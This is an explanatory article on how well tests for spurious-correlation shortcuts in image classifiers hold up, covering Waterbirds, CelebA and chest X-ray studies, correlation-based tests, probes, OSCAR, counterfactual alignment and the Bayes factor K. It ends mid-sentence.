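# How reliable are tests for spurious correlations in image classifiers when pixels and annotations are noisy?

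## What a shortcut test is asked to detect

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a picture. Training adjusts the network until its answers match the labels on a large collection of example images. The network can learn any pattern that helps it match them, even one unrelated to the thing the label names. If most of the gull photographs show the sea, for example, the network may learn to use the sea to identify gulls, and may then mislabel a gull in a car park.

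Researchers call this kind of hint a spurious correlation, meaning an association between a class label and a feature that does not define the class. The association may not hold in other data. If a trained model uses the feature to make predictions, the feature is a shortcut. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) cites chest X-ray classifiers that relied on physical features of the scanner, which did not help at a new hospital.

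A shortcut test checks whether a model relies on a spurious correlation. Many tests need two annotations on every image, one for the class and one for the suspected feature, which is called the attribute (A).

### The Waterbirds dataset

Much of the work on such tests uses Waterbirds, an artificial dataset that Sagawa, Koh and colleagues built around a shortcut they chose (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019). *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) still uses it as a benchmark.

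The birds come from Caltech-UCSD Birds, a collection of photographs that records each bird's species and includes a mask marking the pixels that belong to it. Sagawa and colleagues labelled seabirds (such as albatrosses, gulls and pelicans) and waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes) as waterbirds, and every other species as a landbird. They then cut out each bird using its mask and pasted it onto a scene from Places, a database of landscape and interior photographs. The water scenes show ocean or a natural lake, and the land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land.

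A group is all images that share one class label and one attribute value, so two classes and two backgrounds make four groups. In their text, Sagawa and colleagues give only the total number of training images, 4,795, and the size of the smallest group, 56. The full breakdown is in the supplement to *ExMap* (2024), a paper on making classifiers less dependent on shortcuts.

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
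|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |

The training figures match the original description. They total 4,795, and the 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land each make up 5.0% of their class. These are the minority groups, in which the spurious correlation does not hold. *Just Train Twice* (2021), which proposes a training method for data without group labels, identifies the same two groups.

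In the validation and test sets, background carries no information about class. Half of each class appears on water and half on land (to within one landbird in the validation set). The classes remain unequal in size, with landbirds making up 78% of the test images. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds to get usable measurements on the rare groups. If they had kept the 95% rule, the validation set would have held about 13 waterbirds on land, and one misclassified bird would have changed that group's accuracy by nearly eight percentage points. They could balance the sets only because they were constructing the images, and they warn that an ordinary validation set would have the same skew as the training data.

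### Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy

The ordinary way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimization, or ERM. Out of all the settings θ that the network could take, training looks for the one with the lowest average loss over the n training images:

θ_ERM = arg min over θ of (1/n) Σ loss(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an image, yᵢ is its class label, and the loss is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. An ERM model is a model trained this way. The formula does not include the attribute and weights every image equally, so the 56 waterbirds on land have little influence on training compared with the 3,498 landbirds on land. A rule that ignored the bird and answered "waterbird" for water backgrounds and "landbird" for land backgrounds would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%), but on exactly half of the test images.

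Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy that a model has on any group. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, write it as a minimum over the groups, which in the notation used here becomes

WGA = min over (y, a) of P(Ŷ = y | Y = y, A = a)

with Ŷ for the model's prediction. It is a floor: however the mix of the four groups changes, overall accuracy cannot drop below it.

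Average accuracy can be much higher than worst-group accuracy. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned ResNet-50, a standard image network, by ERM on Waterbirds. The network classified every training image correctly, but on test images its average accuracy was 97.3% and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. The slides for the paper list the test error for each group: 0.4% for landbirds on land, 5% for waterbirds on water, 21% for landbirds on water and 40% for waterbirds on land.

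The 97.3% is an average that weights each group by its share of the *training* set. Counting every image in the balanced test set equally gives about 87%, based on the group errors from the slides. A user would get the higher figure if new images resembled the training data.

### Association, reliance and harm

"Does this classifier have a spurious correlation problem?" can mean at least three things, and papers and practitioners often run them together.

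One question is whether the label and the attribute are associated in the data, which can be answered from a table of group counts without a model. They are clearly associated in the Waterbirds training set but not in the test set. The answer therefore depends on the dataset, and someone who computed it on the test images would find no association even though the model had learned from images where it was very strong.

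A shortcut test may also be asked to detect reliance, which is whether the trained model uses the attribute. This is a causal question about one model, and the direct way to approach it is to change the attribute and observe the predictions. *ExMap* reports an experiment of this type, in which removing the background from the Waterbirds images reduced the ERM model's mean accuracy from 98.1% to 44.2%. A fall of that size is hard to explain if the model used only the birds. The figure is not a clean measure of reliance, though, because 44.2% is worse than random guessing on a two-class task. Losing a helpful cue can't fully explain that, and the empty background probably biased the predictions as well.

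A shortcut test may also be asked to detect harm, meaning that the model's use of the attribute causes errors. Whether it does depends on the images the model is used on. A water background helps the model classify waterbirds but hurts it on landbirds, so a model used only on the majority groups, waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, could rely on the background for years without causing noticeable problems. The best evidence of harm in the Waterbirds figures comes from comparing backgrounds within one class. The error rate for waterbirds is 5% on water and 40% on land, while for landbirds it is 0.4% on land and 21% on water. Comparisons across classes are weaker evidence. The model makes more errors on waterbirds on water than on landbirds on land, even though the background favours the right answer in both groups, probably because waterbirds are rarer in training or harder to recognise.

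The answers can differ, as an experiment with coloured digits shows. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) took handwritten digits and coloured each one red or green. *Fishr* (2021) describes the set-up in detail. The task is to tell digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9, but a quarter of the class labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that uses only shape can be right at most 75% of the time. Colour agrees with the label in 90% of one half of the training data, 80% of the other half, and only 10% of the test data. An ERM model trained on the coloured images classifies mainly by colour and does worse than chance on the test set. An ERM model trained on greyscale versions of the same images scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% at test.

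The association between label and colour is the same for both models because it is a property of the data. The greyscale model's input contains no colour, so it can't use the association. Bell and colleagues use this example to argue that no statistic computed from labels and attributes alone can determine whether a shortcut matters. The argument seems right, because such a statistic would give two very different models the same score.

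A classifier cannot rely on an attribute that is too hard to learn, even if the attribute is present in the image and correlated with class. Bell and colleagues built a dataset of animals and plants photographed in Asia or Europe. They used the same group sizes as Waterbirds, so continent is as strongly correlated with class as background is in Waterbirds. A simple classifier trained on a pretrained network's features could tell animals from plants but identified the continent no better than chance. Bell and colleagues conclude that the dataset has no practical spurious correlation. The evidence is strong but not conclusive, because training the full network might extract information about continent that the simple classifier missed.

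Results on the same dataset also suggest that accuracy can differ between groups even when a model doesn't rely on the suspected attribute. The ERM model apparently didn't use that attribute, but its accuracy still varied across the four groups, with a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points, about half the 12.7 for Waterbirds.

Harm can also change while the association stays fixed. Sagawa and colleagues trained the same network by ERM on the same Waterbirds images under different settings. Worst-group accuracy was 60.0% with ordinary training, 21.3% with a much stronger penalty on large network weights, and 6.7% when they stopped after a single pass through the data. Average test accuracy stayed above 93% in all three cases.

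A model can also show signs of relying on a shortcut when its worst group does well. *ExMap* includes a model repaired with DFR, which retrains only the last layer of a network on data with equal groups. That model's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.1%. But removing the backgrounds cut the mean accuracy of a DFR model from 94.6% to 64.7%. The model may still have been using the background in a way that rarely led to mistakes, or a bird on a blank background may be so unlike the training images that any network would do poorly. We can't tell which from the accuracies alone.

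### False negatives and false positives

Since there are three questions, a test can be wrong in six ways.

| Question | False negative | False positive |
|---|---|---|
| Association | No association found, although label and attribute go together in the data | An association found that the data do not contain |
| Reliance | No shortcut reported, although the model uses one | A shortcut reported, although the model ignores the attribute |
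| Harm | No errors traced to the shortcut, although its use causes some | Errors put down to the shortcut that have another cause |

Without further qualification, "false negative" means the one about reliance: a test result that reports no shortcut although the model uses one.

People can easily make these errors by correctly answering the wrong question. Someone who takes the colour association in the digit data as proof of a shortcut gets a false positive for the greyscale model. Someone who looks for an association in the Waterbirds test set, correctly finds none, and concludes that the ERM model has no shortcuts gets a false negative. Looking for harm in the training images also misses it, because the ERM model classifies all of them correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. A small group is enough to produce a false positive about harm. With 13 images and a true accuracy of 60%,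 the standard error is about 14 percentage points, so a poor score may be due to chance.

Many tests measure one thing to draw conclusions about another. For example, Bell and colleagues propose a Bayes factor, K, that compares two trained models on the group that a shortcut should harm most. They use this harm to infer reliance on the shortcut, which is reasonable when the group labels are correct and the images are clean.

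### Where the disturbances enter

Pixel noise covers part or all of the background or the bird with random values, which makes the feature in question harder to recognise. Incomplete background removal spoils the intervention on the image, because a picture meant to show only the bird still contains some of its surroundings, or a picture with the bird taken out still has a bird-shaped hole. Random flips corrupt the annotations but leave the image unchanged. Each binary attribute label has a probability p of being switched to its opposite, such as from "water" to "land", and at p = 50% the labels hold no information.

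Some of these disturbances can change the model, while others affect only the test. An ERM model never uses attribute labels, as Stromberg and colleagues point out, so flipping them cannot change what it has learned. If the model relies on the background and a test stops finding that shortcut after the flips, the result is a false negative. Background left in an ablated image doesn't change the model either, because training has already finished. Noise in the training images, however, can change what the model learns. A network trained on birds against unrecognisable backgrounds may never learn to use the background, and then a test that finds no shortcut is correct.

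## Tests based on correlation

The tests in this section measure how closely two things vary together. The pair may be the class label and the attribute, the attribute and the model's predictions, or the parts of an image that influence two different models' predictions. The choice of pair determines whether a test can assess association, reliance or harm, and which disturbances can make its result unreliable.

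### Association between label and attribute

The cheapest test needs only the two annotations on each image, the class label Y and the attribute A. It counts how often each combination occurs and measures how far the counts are from independence. Bell and colleagues describe mutual information as a common measure for this purpose:

I(Y; A) = Σ P(y, a) · log₂ [ P(y, a) / (P(y) P(a)) ]

The sum runs over every combination of class and attribute value. The result, in bits if the logarithms are base 2, is how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the class. It is zero if the two are independent. For two classes of equal size, it is one bit if the attribute determines the class.

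The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two yes-or-no variables. Let p₁₁ be the share of images that show waterbirds on water, p₀₀ landbirds on land, p₁₀ waterbirds on land and p₀₁ landbirds on water. Then

φ = (p₁₁ p₀₀ − p₁₀ p₀₁) / √( P(waterbird) · P(landbird) · P(water) · P(land) )

Phi runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no association.

Take a simplified Waterbirds with equally many waterbirds and landbirds, where 95% of each class is on the matching background. The two majority groups each hold 47.5% of the images and the two minority groups 2.5%, so

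φ = (0.475 × 0.475 − 0.025 × 0.025) / 0.25 = 0.90

I = 0.95 × log₂(0.475 / 0.25) + 0.05 × log₂(0.025 / 0.25) = 0.880 − 0.166 ≈ 0.71 bits

When classes and backgrounds are both evenly split, both measures depend only on how often label and attribute agree.

| Agreement | Phi | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.53 |
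| 95% | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| 99.5% | 0.99 | 0.95 |

The real Waterbirds training set also follows the 95% rule, but its group counts give a phi of 0.87 and mutual information of only 0.54 bits. About 77% of its images are landbirds, so the class is less uncertain to begin with. Someone who compares two datasets by mutual information could therefore mistake a difference in class balance for a difference in the strength of the spurious correlation.

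Mutual information also has no sign. With equal class sizes, the coloured digits have a mutual information of 0.53 bits both in the half of the training data with 90% agreement and in the test data with 10% agreement. Phi changes from 0.80 to −0.80, so it shows the reversal that causes the ERM model to make wrong predictions.

A significance test adds little, because even a weak correlation can be significant when there are many images. For a table of two classes and two attribute values, the usual chi-squared statistic equals nφ², where n is the number of images, and values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. With 4,795 images, a φ of 0.03 would be significant.

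Both measures capture only the association between the attribute and the class. When Bell and colleagues added noise to the backgrounds of Waterbirds images, and separately to the birds, mutual information stayed the same because the annotations had not changed. They proposed K because mutual information does not reflect how easily a network can learn the attribute or the class. Errors in the attribute labels do affect both measures, and random flips shrink phi by a factor that depends on the flip probability.

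Phi is still a sensible first check, since it takes almost no compute and can rank a long list of annotated attributes by how useful each could be to a model as a shortcut.

### Accuracy gaps between groups

The next test needs a trained model and test images with both annotations. Within one class, it compares the model's accuracy on images with different attribute values:

gap(y) = P(Ŷ = y | Y = y, A = a) − P(Ŷ = y | Y = y, A = a′)

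The ERM model of Sagawa and colleagues classifies waterbirds 35 percentage points more accurately on water backgrounds than on land backgrounds, and landbirds about 21 points more accurately on land than on water. The test set has 642 waterbirds on each background, so the standard error of the 35-point gap is only about two points.

Comparing a model's accuracy on images with and without an attribute measures harm directly, but whether the model relies on the attribute has to be inferred. That inference is safest when the two groups differ only in the attribute, which is roughly true in an artificial dataset such as Waterbirds. In ordinary photographs, gulls away from the sea might also be smaller in the frame or worse lit, so a model that ignored the sea could still do worse on them.

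Bell and colleagues use the standard deviation of the ERM model's accuracy over all groups, which also reflects differences between classes. It ranged from 0.65 points on ImageNetBG, a set of photographs in nine broad classes made for studying backgrounds, to 35.68 points on the coloured digits. The version of ImageNetBG they used has no background annotations, so the groups were presumably just the classes. Similar accuracy on all classes is a fair reason to drop a dataset as a benchmark for repair methods, but it is not evidence that the model ignored the backgrounds.

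Some groups are harder to classify even without a shortcut. One way to account for this is to train a second model on balanced data and compare the two. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) did this with CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The task was to tell blond hair from other hair, and gender was the suspected shortcut. The biased model's training set contained 4,975 blond women, 4,975 men with other hair, 25 blond men and 25 women with other hair, so 99.5% of the images showed either a blond woman or a man with other hair.

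On a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each class, the biased ResNet-50 had a worst-group accuracy of 20.8%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model was systematically wrong about that group. The balanced model did much better on its worst group, which suggests that image difficulty doesn't fully explain the biased model's errors.

Real data seldom allow such a clean comparison. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) studied the detection of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors treat the condition with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on the X-ray, so a model can learn to look for the tube. The tested model's AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen sick patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, was 0.840 for images with drains and 0.812 for images without. An earlier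 network cited in the paper had a far larger gap, 0.940 against 0.770.

The model may still rely on drains despite the small gap. Pedersen and colleagues obtained drain labels for healthy patients as well as sick ones, which suggests that they calculated a separate AUC within each subgroup. In that case, every image in a subgroup has the same drain status, so the drain cannot help the model rank sick patients above healthy ones. A model that relied heavily on drains could then have similar AUCs in both subgroups and still often rank healthy patients with drains above sick patients without them. Some of the drain labels were also wrong.

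### Linear probes

Most of a neural network turns an image into a list of numbers called features. The last layer combines these with learned weights to produce a score for each class. To build a linear probe, a researcher leaves the network as it is and trains a new last layer that predicts the attribute:

P(A = 1 | x) = σ(w · h(x) + b)

Here h(x) is the list of features for image x, w and b are the weights the probe learns, and σ turns any number into a probability. The researcher needs access to the network's internals and attribute labels for the images, but not class labels. A high AUC means the attribute is easy to read from the features.

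But a network's features contain a lot of information that its last layer doesn't use. Achara and colleagues trained probes on models that had seen different numbers of counterexamples, meaning images from the two minority groups. The models were ResNet-50 and InceptionV3 networks trained to detect either blond hair in CelebA or pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in the chest X-ray collection CheXpert, with sex as the suspected shortcut.

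| Probe AUC for the attribute | 25 counterexamples per minority group | 1,000 | 2,500 (balanced) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 0.982 | 0.978 | 0.972 |
| CelebA, InceptionV3 | 0.944 | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| CheXpert, ResNet-50 | 0.924 | 0.901 | 0.909 |
| CheXpert, InceptionV3 | 0.877 | 0.792 | 0.758 |

On CelebA with ResNet-50, the probe barely separates a model that was wrong about most of its worst group from one trained on balanced data. The balanced model scored 0.972, which alone would give an auditor good reason to suspect it. On CheXpert with InceptionV3, the score falls as the training data become more balanced, but an auditor would need the balanced model for comparison to see this. The biased CheXpert model scored 0.877, lower than the balanced CelebA model, so no fixed threshold would sort these models correctly.

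A high AUC is unsurprising because Achara and colleagues started from networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs. Such networks learn many visual properties of faces before any training on hair.

Another way to test reliance on the attribute is to delete the direction w from the features and see whether the predictions change. When Achara and colleagues did this, the predictions barely changed. They take this to mean that the models' reliance on the attribute is not confined to one direction. That seems plausible for the biased CelebA model, whose worst-group accuracy is hard to explain unless the model uses gender. The deletion test would have given a false negative for that model.

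So a probe tests whether the attribute is available to the last layer, which it must be before the model can rely on it. A negative result is therefore more useful than a positive one. Bell and colleagues found that a simple classifier could not tell Asia from Europe using a pretrained network's features, which gave them some reason to doubt that a model would use continent as a shortcut. But a probe can miss information that the features encode in a more complex form.

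Probes at many depths of the network can also predict the class instead of the attribute. Pedersen and colleagues attached 17 probes to the image network of MedCLIP, a medical model trained on X-rays and text, and trained each one to detect disease. At each depth they recorded confidence, which they define as how far the predicted probabilities were from 0.5. They followed the method of Boland and colleagues, who had found with artificial shortcuts that confidence rises late in the network when the shortcut is in one place, such as a red square, and early when it is spread across the image, such as noise.

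For pneumothorax in one collection, confidence stayed low through the first 13 blocks and then rose. Pedersen and colleagues interpret the late rise as a sign that the model uses drains. The evidence is weak, because confidence rose to between 0.35 and 0.41 for sick patients both with and without drains, and a model that had learned to recognise the collapsed lung itself might well show the same pattern. In a second collection, confidence rose early, as it would if the model used differences between X-ray machines. But the test set had only four sick patients from one machine, and that machine's images also had a letter "R" in the corner. Pedersen and colleagues accept that they can't tell from the curves which kind of shortcut the model used there.

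### Conditional dependence

Another approach compares the attribute directly with the model's output. A simple correlation between the two is misleading, even for a perfect model. Suppose a bird classifier never uses the background and never makes a mistake. Its predictions on the Waterbirds training images match the class labels, so they correlate with the background as strongly as the labels do (phi = 0.87). Treating that correlation as evidence that the model relies on the background would give a false positive.

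The way round this is to compare only images with the same label. Among waterbirds, the perfect classifier always answers "waterbird", whatever is behind the bird, and the correlation disappears. A conditional dependence test checks whether

A ⊥ Ŷ | Y

holds, meaning that the attribute and the prediction are independent once the label is known. If it fails, the test reports that the model uses the attribute.

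Reimers, Runge and Denzler justify the test in *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks*. They start from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that if two variables are dependent, either one causes the other or a third variable causes both. The prediction can't cause a feature of the image, because the network computes the prediction afterwards. In their causal model, the only possible common cause is the true class, which influences both the feature and everything else the network sees. Holding the class fixed removes the dependence it creates, so any dependence that remains must come from the feature influencing the prediction.

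The researchers tested the argument on a problem with a known answer. Each image showed either a box or a cross, with a little random noise on every pixel. Seven small patterns occurred in every box and in no cross. The network had a single filter of six pixels, so it could learn only one pattern, and the researchers could see which one from the filter. All seven patterns correlated almost perfectly with the output, each explaining at least 97.8% of its variance. When the researchers conditioned on the class, only the pattern in the filter was significant. The p-values for the other six ranged from 0.38 to 0.98.

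This was possible because the pixel noise varied the strength of each pattern slightly from box to box, and the network's output followed the variations in the pattern it used. Conditional tests depend on such variation within a class. If every waterbird were on water, there would be no waterbirds on land to compare them with. The tests also fail if the model's answers never vary within a class, as on the Waterbirds training images, which the ERM model classifies perfectly. They then need the model's numerical scores, or images that the model sometimes gets wrong.

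Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data via Coditional Adversarial Debiasing*, prove the point about the ideal classifier for the case where all relationships are linear. Let S be the real signal, such as the shape of an animal, and let the attribute be partly determined by it in the biased data:

A = α₁S + α₂A*, with A* independent of S

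Y = ζ₁S

The ideal classifier recovers S and outputs ζ₁S. The covariance of this output with the attribute is ζ₁α₁Var(S), which is zero only if the data are unbiased or there is nothing to predict. A test without conditioning will therefore flag a perfect model on biased data. Subtracting the part of each variable that the label explains makes the covariance exactly zero, because the ideal output equals the label and nothing remains of it. Since this proof relies on the output equaling the label, it does not guarantee that an imperfect model will pass a conditional test.

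The set-up also excludes attributes that influence the label. The paper's example is a system that predicts absence from work, where sex can affect the outcome through pregnancy. Sex then helps determine the label, which violates the assumption behind the proof.

For Waterbirds, the error rates of the ERM model imply a phi between prediction and background of 0.42 among the waterbirds in the test set and 0.33 among the landbirds. When the model outputs only one of two class labels, phi is another form of the accuracy gap, because prediction and background are independent within a class exactly when accuracy is the same on both backgrounds. The conditional test is more useful when the model outputs scores, because it can then detect reliance on the background that causes no errors on the test images. For example, a water background may raise a landbird's waterbird score from 0.1 to 0.4 without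 changing the predicted class. The test also works for continuous attributes, such as a patient's age.

The result of a test depends partly on which measure of dependence the researcher chooses. Reimers, Penzel and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features*, applied three measures to classifiers of skin lesions. For the simplest, partial correlation, they subtracted the class average from both the attribute and the model's score, then calculated the share of variance that one explains in the other. They repeated the calculation on a thousand random shuffles of the values and counted the original result as significant if it exceeded 99% of the shuffled ones. Partial correlation finds only linear relationships, while the other two measures, a test based on decision trees (FCIT) and one based on kernels (HSIC), can also find nonlinear ones.

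Partial correlation, a decision-tree test and a kernel test were checked for false positives on features that should contain little or no useful information, such as the lesion's angle in the image and the image's file number. The reported results cover 23 classifier outputs and four such features, or 92 trials per measure. At a 1% significance level, about one false positive per measure would be normal. Partial correlation gave one, the decision-tree test four and the kernel test twelve. The trials are not independent, since the classifiers share test images, and a file number may be related to the hospital that supplied the image. Still, the kernel test's rate of 13% is too high to accept a single positive result from it without support from another measure.

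With that caution, Reimers and colleagues report that the classifiers, like dermatologists, used the asymmetry and border of a lesion to recognise melanoma, but did not use its colour. The classifiers also used age, skin colour and the colourful patches that appear beside harmless moles in one collection of photographs.

A deeper weakness is the assumption that the class is the only common cause. The label "waterbird" covers both gulls and ducks. In ordinary photographs, gulls are more often over the sea and ducks on lakes, so a model that recognised gulls more easily would give scores that varied with the type of water even if it used only the birds' pixels. Reimers and colleagues avoid the problem by treating an image as a set of mutually independent features. In later work on skin lesions, they acknowledge that real features are not independent, since the length of a lesion's border, for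 example, contains information about its area. A positive result from a conditional test therefore means that the model uses either the attribute or something associated with it within the class.

### OSCAR

OSCAR, the main contribution of Achara and colleagues, moves the comparison from predictions to image regions. The idea is that if a hair classifier has learned to use gender, it should pay attention to the same parts of a face as a gender classifier does. The method needs images with both annotations, and it compares three models:

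- the test model, which is the classifier under suspicion;
- the attribute model, which predicts the attribute, such as gender;
- the baseline model, which does the same task as the test model but learned from balanced data.

For each model and test image, the researchers computed an attribution map, which scores each part of the image by how much it contributed to the prediction. They mostly used Grad-CAM, a common method that computes these scores from the network's last convolutional layers. They divided the images into regions, averaged the scores within each region, and ranked the regions from most to least important. Each model's profile consists of the median rank of each region over all test images.

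Two face classifiers may have similar profiles simply because both look at faces. OSCAR therefore uses a partial correlation, which removes whatever the baseline model's profile can explain. If r_TA is the correlation between the profiles of the test and attribute models, and r_TB and r_AB are their correlations with the baseline model, then

ρ = (r_TA − r_TB · r_AB) / √( (1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_AB²) )

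A ρ near 1 means that where the test model departs from the baseline, it departs in the direction of the attribute model. Achara and colleagues shuffled the region labels 10,000 times and recalculated ρ each time to judge whether its value could be due to chance. They also resampled the test images 10,000 times to get a confidence interval.

For the heavily biased ResNet-50 models, ρ was 0.96 to 0.97 on CelebA and 0.90 to 0.92 on CheXpert, depending on how the images were divided. With InceptionV3, it was 0.85 to 0.86 on CelebA and 0.76 to 0.80 on CheXpert. For a model that detected Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, with sex as the suspected shortcut, ρ was 0.89.

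In the more informative experiment, Achara and colleagues added counterexamples to the training data. They raised the number of images in each minority group from 25 to 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000, so that the two groups together made up as much as 40% of the 10,000 training images. The worst-group accuracy of the test models rose, and the partial correlations (ρ) fell, towards zero on CheXpert and below zero on CelebA. The probe AUC for CelebA hardly changed over the same range, so OSCAR is sensitive to something that the probe does not detect.

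The plain correlation r_TA would have been a poor substitute because it stayed roughly constant on CheXpert as the counterexamples increased. This suggests that the models for effusion and sex use similar parts of the chest whether or not a shortcut is present.

Achara and colleagues suggest an explanation for the negative values on CelebA. Cues to gender sit in particular places on the face, so a model with enough counterexamples learns to avoid them, while cues to sex in an X-ray are spread over the whole image. They present this as a human explanation that may not match how the models work. Their permutation test is two-sided, so a strongly negative ρ would also count as significant, and a user who looked only at the p-value could report a shortcut in a model that was avoiding one.

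The p-values may also be too small. At the image size the researchers used, the last convolutional layers of a ResNet-50 have only 7 × 7 positions. They stretched these coarse maps to the full image before dividing it into regions, so neighbouring regions have similar values. Shuffling the regions destroys this similarity, so shuffled profiles produce weaker chance correlations than the profiles of two unrelated models would. The fall in ρ as counterexamples are added is better evidence than the significance of any single value.

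OSCAR's evidence of reliance is only correlational, because two models can respond to the same region for different reasons. Achara and colleagues also intervened, reducing the weight of the regions that contributed most to ρ and increasing the weight of those linked to the task. The worst-group accuracy of the CelebA ResNet-50 rose from 20.8% to 74.8%. Maps with the same values in displaced positions left it at 21.1% on average, so the location of the regions mattered. The results were much weaker on CheXpert, where worst-group accuracy rose from 25.9% to 30.3% with ResNet-50 and fell slightly with InceptionV3.

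The method also requires aligned images, so that a given region shows the same part of the face or chest in each one. Cropped portraits and chest X-rays roughly meet this requirement, but photographs of birds in different positions do not, so OSCAR would be hard to apply to Waterbirds. OSCAR also depends on attribution maps being faithful to what the model does.

### Counterfactual alignment

Attribution maps leave the image unchanged, whereas *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari, 2023) edits it until one classifier, the base classifier, changes its output, and then checks whether other classifiers' outputs also change. If an edit to a face lowers the output of both a "smiling" classifier and an "arched eyebrows" classifier, the two probably share features.

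Editing pixels directly would often produce meaningless noise that happens to fool the classifier. To keep the pictures realistic, Cohen and colleagues use an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses an image to a short code z and a decoder D turns the code back into an image. They change the code in the direction that lowers the output of the base classifier f_b most quickly:

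z_λ = z₀ − λ · ∂f_b(D(z₀)) / ∂z

They increase the step size λ until the output has dropped by 0.6, or until it starts to rise again. Then they give the original and edited reconstructions to a second classifier f₁ and calculate

relative change = [ f₁(D(z_λ)) − f₁(D(z₀)) ] / [ f_b(D(z_λ)) − f_b(D(z₀)) ]

The ratio is 1 when both outputs change equally, 0 when the second does not change, and −1 when the second changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. Cohen and colleagues prefer this ratio to a correlation coefficient because correlation gave false positives when the second output changed in step with the first but only very slightly.

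As a check, they planted a shortcut in a smile classifier by adding 0.3 times the output of an eyebrow classifier to its output. On an example image, the relative change for arched eyebrows rose from 0.01 to 0.97. This confirms that the method can find a shortcut in about the easiest case, where the second classifier measures exactly the feature that the first one uses.

A comparison of many face classifiers shows more clearly why correlation alone is not enough. The labels "male" and "big nose" are strongly correlated in the training data, and so are the classifiers' predictions, but editing an image to change one had little effect on the other. The labels and predictions for "pointy nose" and "smiling" were only weakly correlated, but editing for one caused a large relative change in the other. A test based on correlation would probably have given a false positive for the first pair and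 a false negative for the second. However, these classifiers differ only in their last layer, so some of the alignment may come from the features they share by design.

Cohen and colleagues used Waterbirds to test three bird classifiers against separate classifiers for water and land backgrounds. They also measured how well each bird classifier performed when the usual link between bird and background was reversed.

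| Bird classifier | Relative change, water | Relative change, land | AUC with the link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.35 | −0.36 | 0.69 |
| GroupDRO | 0.25 | −0.22 | 0.92 |
| Just Train Twice | 0.42 | −0.43 | 0.65 |

The classifier trained with GroupDRO, a method that minimises the error of the worst group, had the smallest relative changes and the highest AUC. The classifier trained with Just Train Twice is informative because the repair failed in this experiment, leaving it with a lower AUC and larger relative changes than the baseline. Ranking the three classifiers by relative change, from smallest to largest, therefore gave the same order as ranking them by AUC, from highest to lowest.

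The size of a relative change is harder to interpret. The bird classifier repaired with GroupDRO still had a relative change of 0.25, despite an AUC of 0.92. In another experiment, a classifier for blond hair in CelebA had an AUC of 0.77 but a relative change of only −0.08 against a gender classifier. After a repair method raised the AUC to 0.93, the relative change was −0.04. A threshold of 0.1 would therefore clear the unrepaired hair classifier and flag the repaired bird classifier. The measure seems suited to comparing versions of one model on one dataset, but much less suited to deciding whether a single model has a shortcut.

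If the autoencoder cannot change a feature, the edited images will not show that change, and the method will miss any shortcut based on that feature. Cohen and colleagues had this problem with Waterbirds because their autoencoder was trained on a broad collection of photographs and was poor at altering birds.

The second classifier may also be wrong about the attribute. Cohen and colleagues imagine a cow classifier that relies on whether there is a beach, and a beach classifier that relies on whether there is a cow. Editing out the beach would change the cow classifier's output but not the beach classifier's, so the relative change would be zero despite the shortcut. The auditor doesn't need attribute labels for the images being edited, but the second classifier was trained on images that someone had labeled for the attribute, and mistakes in those labels can carry over into the test.

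## The Bayes factor K, which compares two trained models

Comparing a suspect classifier with one trained on balanced data helps separate the effect of a shortcut from the difficulty of the images, but most people don't have a balanced dataset to train on. K doesn't require one, because the researcher trains the second model on the same skewed images and changes only how much each image counts.

Bell and colleagues devised K to explain a disagreement between benchmarks. In published results for 22 training methods, DFR had the best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects, plants and animals in settings such as grass, rock and water. Bell and colleagues suspected that datasets differ in how much of their difficulty comes from the spurious correlation, and K is meant to measure this. It describes the combination of a dataset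 and a type of network. A particular classifier can be tested by substituting it for the ERM model, but K was not designed for that use.

### Three factors behind the difficulty

Bell and colleagues argue that the difficulty depends on how often the class and the attribute occur together and how easily the model can learn each. A shortcut should be most harmful when the attribute reliably predicts the class in training and is easy to recognise, while the class is hard to recognise.

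Simulations by Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, support this. Each artificial example consisted of 100 numbers that carried the class and 100 that carried the attribute, all with random noise. The researchers could vary the share of examples in the majority groups, and also the ratio

r = σ²_core / σ²_spu

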